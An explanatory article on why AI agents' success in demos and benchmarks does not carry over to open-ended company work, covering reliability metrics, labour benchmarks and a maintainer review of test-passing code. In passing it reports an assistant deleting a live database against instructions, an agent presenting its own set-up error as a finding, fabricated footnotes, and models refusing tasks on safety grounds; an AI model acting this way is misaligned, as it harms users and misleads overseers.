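# The demo-to-production gap for AI agents: why success on short test tasks does not carry over to open-ended company work

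## What separates a demonstration from production work?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's accounting software. It opens files, runs programs, reads the results and chooses its next step until it finishes or gives up, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Businesses now use agents to change software, manage databases and handle paperwork. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that scores on standard tests are climbing quickly, yet many agents still fail in practice. Engineers use the term *production* for the live setting, where real customers, money and records are involved. The demo-to-production gap is the difference between what an agent can do in a demonstration or test and what it does when people depend on it.

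An AI agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The same model may therefore do well in one company's harness and badly in another's.

### Two jobs

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 24 test tasks for agents, includes a bug report about a small program that reads text tables. The program leaves a stray quotation mark behind when a quoted label ends a line. The agent has to find the cause, repair the program, run the tests it can see and submit one change. Another program then checks the repair against the visible tests, 13 hidden tests and three conversion examples. The agent passes if all of these succeed and it has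 left certain protected files alone.

This is a *bounded task*, which has a fixed goal, all materials supplied, and a known answer or test that shows whether the task succeeded. A program called an *automatic grader* marks the result as pass or fail without human judgement.

Suppose a finance director asks an agent to rework the company's invoice reconciliation, which means checking each supplier's bill against what the company ordered and received. The director says only that too many invoices get stuck and the process needs fixing. Nobody has said how many is too many, which checks can be dropped, or whether a faster process would be better if it occasionally let an overpayment through. This is *open-ended work*, in which the goal, the limits or the standard of success must be partly worked out during the work. It is also *proprietary work*, because it depends on the organisation's private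 code, data, rules and habits.

Invoice processing can be a bounded task, just as bug fixing can. In a task by Zhu and colleagues, the agent receives six supplier invoices, matches them line by line against purchase orders and delivery receipts, enters only the fully matching ones in the accounts and reports every discrepancy. The grader has the exact list of correct entries. The task is bounded because they decided beforehand what counts as a match and included every relevant document.

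Companies have rarely done that work. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) drew up a research catalogue of 200 specialised agents at the business-software firm SAP. Eight of them handle payments to suppliers. One extracts data from scanned invoices, another checks that data against purchase orders, contracts and business rules, a third looks for probable duplicates, and a fourth reconciles the company's books with the suppliers' statements. Agents elsewhere in the catalogue handle payments that cover half an invoice or several invoices at once.

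Written rules may also be wrong. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on the background information that agents receive, gives the example of a $45,000 invoice. The company's written procedure sends any invoice under $50,000 through standard approval. A policy from October 2024 requires the procurement department to review everything above $25,000, but nobody updated the procedure. The supplier's record is also flagged for procurement review, but the procedure doesn't include checking the flag, so the agent ignores it and proceeds. A clerk who had worked there for a few years would probably have known that the invoice needed review.

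A grader cannot make the final judgment on this kind of work. That judgment is *acceptance*, the decision by the person who would normally receive the work that it is fit to use as delivered. *Review effort* is the human time and expertise needed to decide whether an agent's output is acceptable and to locate its faults. For the stray quotation mark, an engineer reads a short change and a page of test results. The invoice process takes a reviewer who knows the suppliers, the contracts and the ledger, and who also considers invoices that have not arrived yet.

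### The conditions compared

The two jobs differ as tasks. Demonstration and production differ in the conditions around the task, and the table sets these out.

| | Demonstration | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | The developer or test author, who may know what the system does well | A customer or manager, or simply whatever arrives that day |
| How complete are the instructions? | Goal, limits and materials all stated | Partial; the agent must find the rest or ask |
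| Does anyone know the answer? | Yes, or a test settles it | Often not; the recipient has to judge |
| How long does the work run? | Minutes or hours | Often days or weeks, then upkeep |
| How many attempts are there? | As many as the presenter likes | Usually one per case, and every case counts |
| What private context does it need? | None, or all of it comes with the task | Internal code, records and rules, some of them unwritten |
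| Can people undo the agent's actions? | Yes, by resetting the test environment | Sometimes; payments and sent emails are hard to recall |
| Who pays for a mistake? | Almost nobody | The company, its customers or its suppliers |

Real cases can have features from both columns. A bug repair is production work if customers use the program, and some demonstrations run for weeks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) sort tests of agents by similar features, including whether the agent works among live users and whether the task would take a person days instead of minutes. They treat no single feature as decisive.

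A small change in a request can make a demonstration task much more like production work. In an interview in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026), the engineer Suman Debnath gives the example of scheduling a meeting. In a demonstration, the user asks for a meeting at 3 p.m. A real user asks for one next week, but not on Tuesday, and the agent has to deal with time zones and several people's calendars. Debnath would let agents work unsupervised where people can easily reverse the result, the agent has the context it needs, and inputs and outputs are predictable. Most demonstrations meet all three conditions, which is part of why they go well.

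### Two selection effects

A demonstration has to work only once, while production work has to come out right nearly every time. The chances of meeting these two standards diverge quickly as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on any one attempt, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is p^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once but a 42% chance of succeeding every time. Over ten attempts, the figures are nearly 100% and about 6%.

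An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. One agent might complete the same three of four tasks on every run and always fail the fourth, while another completes each of the four tasks on three runs out of four. Both average 75%. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them with a measure of consistency, which takes the success rate p on each task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.25. A company could give the first agent the three tasks it can do and assign the fourth to a person, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work.

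An agent can fail at a task it has already completed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes this to randomness during execution, ambiguity in the wording of the task, and differences in how the agent behaves from run to run. In production, the severity of a failure also matters. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. In a success rate, that deletion would count the same as a formatting error.

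The other selection effect arises because people tend to show the attempts that worked and leave out the failures, even when they have no intent to mislead. Suppose an agent completes some task one time in five. A presenter who records ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success, and the recording of that success may look just like a recording of an agent that never fails. Unless the presenter discloses the number of attempts, viewers learn that the agent can succeed but very little about how often it does.

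Accounts of an agent's success can also leave out human help. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed long real-world trials of agents and found that human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded, and that the people who ran the experiment were often the only ones to write it up. They still think such trials are valuable, because a best case under favourable conditions gives early warning of abilities that may soon be common. That seems right, but a single success shows only that a task is feasible, and a company about to hand over its invoices needs to know how the typical attempt turns out.

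### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars showed the same gap between demonstration and production earlier. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made the comparison in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He traces the first demonstrations to the 1980s and mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at the Google project that became Waymo took him for a perfect drive around Palo Alto. (Electrek (2025), reporting on an earlier talk, says the ride was in 2013 and lasted about half an hour with no human intervention.) Karpathy thought then that self-driving was very close, but more than a decade later he told Patel that it was still "not even near done".

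His explanation is a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and Karpathy says each nine takes the same amount of work. The failure rate falls from one drive in ten to one in a hundred and then one in a thousand. Each improvement is harder to see than the last, and a passenger on a single trip can hardly tell these systems apart, since even a car with only its first nine gives a perfect ride nine times out of ten.

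Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. He estimates that his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, but he offers no measurements to support the claim. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lends it some support. It argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace miles with nobody at the wheel, because simulations and human drivers smooth over awkward situations without anyone noticing. If so, the later failures are both rare and hard to find before launch. Waymo has an interest in saying this because, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes, the argument favours the company with the longest head start.

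The gap eventually narrowed. Waymo's project began in 2009, and by March 2026 the company had passed 220 million fully autonomous miles. Waymo (2026) reported that its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

Automating office work may not take as long as self-driving. Patel argued that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy doubted how much of this ability the models really have, but he agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. He still thought the comparison applied to serious production code, where one error can leak the personal data of millions of people.

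His view of agents has also changed since then. In a February 2026 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% of it. This shift is a reason to expect the nines to come faster in software than they did in self-driving cars. It is weaker evidence about production work, because someone who sets the tasks, knows the code and judges the result avoids several of the difficulties in the table.

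### Benchmarks as demonstrations

A benchmark is a systematic form of demonstration in which researchers compare many systems on a fixed set of tasks, usually with an automatic grader. Its designers choose the tasks in advance and report failures as well as successes, which prevents the worst cherry-picking. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, gave every model the same twenty-four tasks and gave no model extra tasks after seeing the first results.

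However, people still choose the tasks, and good test-writing practice leads them to choose bounded ones. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an output passes, and that each task should come with a known working solution. This is sound advice, but it excludes the finance director's request, on which two experts could easily disagree. A benchmark also may not measure repeatability. Zhu and colleagues never repeat a task under identical conditions, and they warn that a high completion rate is not the same as stable results across reruns. Kapoor and colleagues worry that developers can train a model to do well on any task precise enough to grade automatically, so it can improve on the test without gaining the broader ability.

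Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Designers who must run hundreds of tasks cannot spend a thousand dollars on each, so agents often work on small budgets. Kapoor and colleagues note that a capable agent may fail because it hits a usage limit or a CAPTCHA. Sometimes the task itself is faulty. Anthropic describes a problem found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work. A task may ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check one particular place. An agent that saves a working script somewhere else fails, although in an office a colleague would just move the file.

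## How large is the gap?

Tests measure acceptance more closely when they use jobs that somebody has already paid for and have people judge whether the buyer would accept the result. Few such tests exist because they are slow and expensive to run. On 2026 tests that required finished professional work, the best agents completed between none and just under half of the tasks. On GDPval, an OpenAI test with tidier tasks, the best agents had already matched human experts. Much of this spread comes from differences in the work testers gave the agents.

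### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the test. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. Another needs a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice recording. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and about $633.

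The agent receives the client's written brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They rate it as unacceptable and worse than the freelancer's, acceptable and as good, or acceptable and better. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that receive either of the last two ratings. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

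Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page reports 94.4% agreement between them. The verdicts may be sound, but this figure alone doesn't show it, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. The July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the figure first published for Fable 5, 16.1%, which differs by less than one project.) If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of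 error on Fable 5's score would be roughly five percentage points either way, and even the bottom of that range is well above any score from 2025. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the newest agents can do.

Better models account for only part of the sixfold rise. In 2025 the testers allowed each agent $30 per project. By July 2026 they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, because the working agents overrated their own output. These changes are fair, since a company would use the best setup it could get. But the two scores measure whole systems, and nobody has published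 how much of the gain came from the models alone. The $150 allowance is also not far below the $200 that the median freelancer charged.

The agents' early failures were often crude. In Scale AI's analysis of the first agents, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. A project could fail in more than one way. For example, a house might change shape from one picture to the next. By July 2026 the faults were harder to see. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but close inspection showed crude, rounded prongs around the stone. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was bare and misshapen.

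An automated judge was much more lenient than the human ones. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to open both deliverables and decide whether a client would accept the AI's, and tuned it until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of about 3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An automated judge can help a developer compare agents, but a company that used this one to decide what to send to clients would send out a lot of bad work.

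The index could overstate or understate how well agents would do at company work. Mazeika and colleagues left out anything that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting weeks for a result, and they checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the job, which makes the projects easier than much company work. But the projects lean towards animation, architecture and product design, where agents are weak, so an office that mainly produces spreadsheets and reports might see a higher success rate. The standard for success is also high, since a real client might well accept work slightly worse than a professional's.

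Among these projects, the kind of work affected the agents' success more than its length. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

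### An employer's own tasks

Unlike freelance briefs, tasks inside an organisation usually don't have to make sense to a stranger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on this kind of task using its own work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small trial by one researcher, Anson Ho. In February 2026, Ho gave agents three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get a usable result. Anthropic's Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for an economic model. The page worked, but its predictions differed widely from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still preferred to start from scratch. The third and dullest task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter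 platform Substack and Epoch's website. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. Ho gave agents a 50% chance of being able to do each task by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029.

Epoch's October 2026 test was larger (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Staff graded the results against a *rubric*, a list of what they would expect from a colleague's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

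In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In one task, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, so someone reading only the write-up could have mistaken a set-up error for a discovery.

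Although Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the house style, the model produced a cluttered chart with too much information to communicate anything well. Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple one. Yet Hong and colleagues had dropped a more basic charting task from the test, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. When testers remove tasks that agents can already do, an average such as the 65% describes only the remaining work and will understate how much of the original job agents now do.

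A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two new ones. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters for anyone who hopes to have an agent check its own work.

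Epoch's results come from one small employer whose staff wrote the tasks, set the standard and graded the work, so an insurer or a hospital cannot infer from them what to expect. The standard may also be unusually high, because the organisation depends entirely on the quality of its research. Still, few other tests come this close to a manager's decision about whether to give a task to an agent instead of an employee, and the graders applied a standard that their own work has to meet.

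### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Epoch's October score was 65%, but none of the tasks was finished, because every output would have been sent back if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues therefore reject the reading that an agent could do about two thirds of the work and leave the rest to a person.

One problem is that rubric items differ in difficulty. The models could suggest promising research directions, but they struggled to turn one into an experiment somebody could run. If an agent collects the easy marks first, the remaining 35% may include most of the skilled work. Items also depend on each other. GPT-6 Astra's pilot could earn marks for clear writing and tidy code, but one setting made its conclusion wrong, along with everything built on it. The agent also doesn't mark which parts are faulty, so the recipient has to check all of the work to find the bad third,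 which sometimes takes longer than doing the task.

An answer can also be faulty because it leaves something out. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from a company that sells training data, a homeowner called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answers that either date would keep her eligible for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It doesn't mention that her eligibility runs out around the end of August 2027, which a good accountant would bring up without being asked, because she would need to know it if the sale were delayed. The omission might fail only one item on a rubric, and every sentence in the answer could still be true.

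APEX-Agents, a test of office work from the hiring and data company Mercor, can be used to measure the difference between partial and complete success. To build it, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days. The teams sent emails, built spreadsheets and wrote reports, producing 33 simulated offices with an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by finding and using those files. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from a particular valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. The professionals estimated that the average task would take them a little under two hours.

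Each task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. An AI judge marks each criterion separately. On a sample of 747 marks, it agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time. That is far more often than the automated judge of freelance work did, probably because the criteria are short statements that are plainly true or false.

In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, meeting 39.5% of the criteria on the average task but fully completing only 24.0% of tasks. GPT-5.2 came next with 23.0%. Google reported 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and several generations of models have appeared since, so the January numbers are useful mainly for comparing partial with complete success. GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no agent completed more than 13.4% in all eight.

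If an agent had a 39.5% chance of meeting each of four criteria, independently of the others, it would complete only about 2% of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed ten times that many. Part of the difference is because some tasks have just one criterion, but it also seems that agents tend to get a task entirely right or go wrong in several places at once. That is better for an employer than a few faults in every task, provided someone can tell the good outputs from the bad.

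More recent tests show the same gap, though scores are higher. Agents' Last Exam, co-led by a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, covers professional tasks such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual report into structured data. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, from late 2026, lists results on 122 tasks, which fixed programs marked against hidden answers. Revenue Bench, from the sales-software company Rox, has 36 sales tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), ten of the 49 models Rox tested never fully completed a task. Rox has a commercial interest in showing that general models struggle with sales work.

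| Test and date | Model | Average with partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% |
| Epoch AI staff tasks, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 65% | None |
| Epoch AI staff tasks, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | None |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% |
| Revenue Bench, December 2026 | Most leading models | About 85–91% | About 30% |

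The rows do not form a trend because their tasks and pass rules differ. Within each row, the partial score is much higher than the completion rate, and the gap varies too much to work out one from the other. A buyer who hears that an agent "scores 90%" on some kind of work should ask whether that is the partial score or the completion rate.

Partial credit is still worth reporting because it shows progress long before complete success does, and because a flawed draft can save an expert time. But an employer deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know whether the agent can complete it, which partial credit doesn't measure. Hong and colleagues therefore expect the economic effect to come in steps, with people giving up each task once a model crosses the threshold on it, as Epoch's staff did with basic charts.

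### The contrast with GDPval

Results on OpenAI's GDPval are much more favourable. Patwardhan and colleagues introduced it in September 2025 with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The model receives instructions and any reference files, and produces a document, slide deck, spreadsheet or similar product. Other experts in the same occupation then compare it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

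GPT-5.2 also completed 23.0% of tasks on APEX-Agents and 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Since the model is the same, or nearly the same, across the tests, the range from 2.5% to 71% has to come from differences in the tasks, the harness and the pass rule.

GDPval supplies the instructions and files with each task, which helps explain why agents score higher on it than on Epoch's jobs, where the agent had to work out for itself what was relevant, and on APEX-Agents, where the right spreadsheet was one file among more than a hundred. It doesn't explain why they also score higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, which, like GDPval, supplies a brief and all the necessary files and compares the result with a professional's. That difference is probably due to the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents that a model can produce by writing text or code, while the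 Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require it to operate design, video or audio software and critically review the output.

A win on GDPval also doesn't mean the work would be accepted. The expert chooses between two versions of the same product and may prefer the model's even though neither is ready to use. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks GDPval has the same weakness as most benchmarks, in that its tasks are "clean" and closed-ended. Models reached parity with experts soon after its release, but the economic effects Ho would have expected did not follow. A February 2026 report by Epoch AI similarly concluded that progress on tests of economic value should go along with usefulness, but that the tasks in these tests are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

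The choice of tasks can also push scores down. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Both would have scored higher if they had not refused some tasks on safety grounds. Kan and colleagues present the test's difficulty as an advantage because it leaves room to tell future models apart. Although this makes GDPx good for ranking models, its scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail at an ordinary company's work.

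APEX-Agents likewise let its task writers try drafts on leading models and revise them based on the results, which tends to produce tasks that are hard for those models. Headlines rarely mention this kind of selection. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents completed about one in four tasks on a new Berkeley benchmark, apparently the first version of Agents' Last Exam. A few months later, the best agent completed 45.9% of version 1.1. The tasks may have changed between versions, so the rise is not a reliable measure of progress, but the headline's figure was out of date by the end of the year.

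### What the figures on company pilots measure

Among the figures from companies that have tried to use AI, the best known is that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It goes back to *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. The team interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

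For AI tools built or adapted for a particular task, they reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. A tool counted as in production only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The remaining 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate by this definition was 75%.

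Most company pilots of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT went well, according to the survey behind Fortune's August 2025 headline that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. About half of organisations had piloted these chatbots, and about 40% had put them to use. Most people have repeated the headline's mistake, which the report's inconsistent wording encouraged. Its summary states that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, but elsewhere it describes the successful 5% as a share of pilots.

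Even the corrected figure deserves little weight. People who attend AI sessions at conferences are not a random sample of managers, and Challapally and colleagues warned that their numbers came from interviews rather than company accounts. A tool that saved time without a visible effect on profit could count as a failure. The report also covered generative AI in general, in the first half of 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now. It is reasonable evidence that many companies found custom tools hard to put into production at that time, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed in late 2026.

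Another popular number comes from the consulting firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate control of risks. People who write that 40% of agent projects "are failing" present this forecast as an observation. Alongside it, Gartner published a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations were investing in agents, but the poll did not count cancellations. A company may also cancel a project for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a budget cut or a better product from another supplier.

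Economists at several central banks and universities have produced much better data on companies, although it covers all uses of AI, not only agents. For *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using samples designed to represent each country's firms. About 70% of the firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

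Executives may not notice small gains, and most of those three years came before coding agents worked well, so the survey can't rule out a larger effect since then. It does show that a firm can use AI for years without its managers seeing any change in results, even if no pilot failed. Its workers may be using AI only for small pieces of their jobs. Polling in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

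## Why can work pass its tests and still be rejected?

An automatic grader can check only what someone programmed it to check. A client may want a report that persuades a board, or code that colleagues can still understand in three years. No program measures either of these directly, so the grader checks a stand-in, such as whether the report contains certain figures or whether the code runs without errors. This is why Mazeika and colleagues had people judge the freelance projects instead of using checklists.

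Software is a good field for studying the difference because open-source projects keep public records of both their tests and their human decisions. A contributor proposes a change as a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and decides whether to *merge* it into the official code. Merging is a form of acceptance, so researchers can compare the maintainer's decision with the grader's result for the same work.

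### How a past change becomes a test

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from twelve projects written in the programming language Python. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain how such a task comes about:

1. The benchmark's builders pick a pull request that maintainers merged in the past, that fixed a publicly reported problem, and that also changed the project's tests.
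2. They restore the project's code to its state just before the merge.
3. They set aside the human author's repair, known as the gold patch, along with the author's new tests.
4. They give the agent the old code and the text of the problem report, but neither the gold patch nor the new tests.
5. When the agent finishes, a program applies its change and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human repair and should now pass, which indicates that the bug is gone. The other group passed before and should still pass, which indicates that nothing else broke.

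The agent succeeds if both groups pass. Anyone can repeat this procedure cheaply for every new model, which is why it became popular. But the tests came from the author of one repair, who wrote them to check it. They don't measure whether the code is readable or duplicates a function the project already has. The benchmark also runs only the test files that the original author touched, so a change can break something elsewhere and still pass.

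To make the tasks fair, the builders had three people check each of about 1,600 candidates for a clear description and reasonable tests, then discarded more than two thirds. The examiners expected about 90% of the remaining tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. If passing tests ever predicts that maintainers will accept a repair, it should do so for small, clearly described repairs like these.

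### Maintainers review the passing changes

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested this in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from mid-2024 to September 2025.

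The maintainers worked on GitHub, the website where they normally review code. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They lacked the automatic checks that usually run alongside a review, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also made the review more lenient than a real one by asking them to overlook missing tests in the changes, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

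Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR measured how often they refused good human work. It mixed in 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. On average they rated these repairs as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%, meaning that they accepted its changes half as often as the human repairs.

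Adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

There is little doubt that the gap exists, since the standard error on the 24 points is only 2.7, but its size is less certain. The 68% baseline comes from 47 repairs, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars leave out. Even if the true baseline were at the bottom of that range, the published averages would imply a gap of about 16 points. METR got nearly the same result with a softer standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

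The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes were of poor quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. In the most serious cases, the change passed every test for the reported problem but did not properly fix it.

The reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Maintainers accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Although they accepted hardly any more from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, many of its failures were milder, with code that worked but was badly written instead of code that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

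METR also found weak evidence that the gap was widening. Automatic scores rose about 10 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. If that continued, the benchmark would become more misleading with each new model. But when METR kept only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. On scikit-learn, adjusted acceptance rose faster than automatic scores.

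The result can also be expressed as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are short and similar in length, so METR is confident only that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

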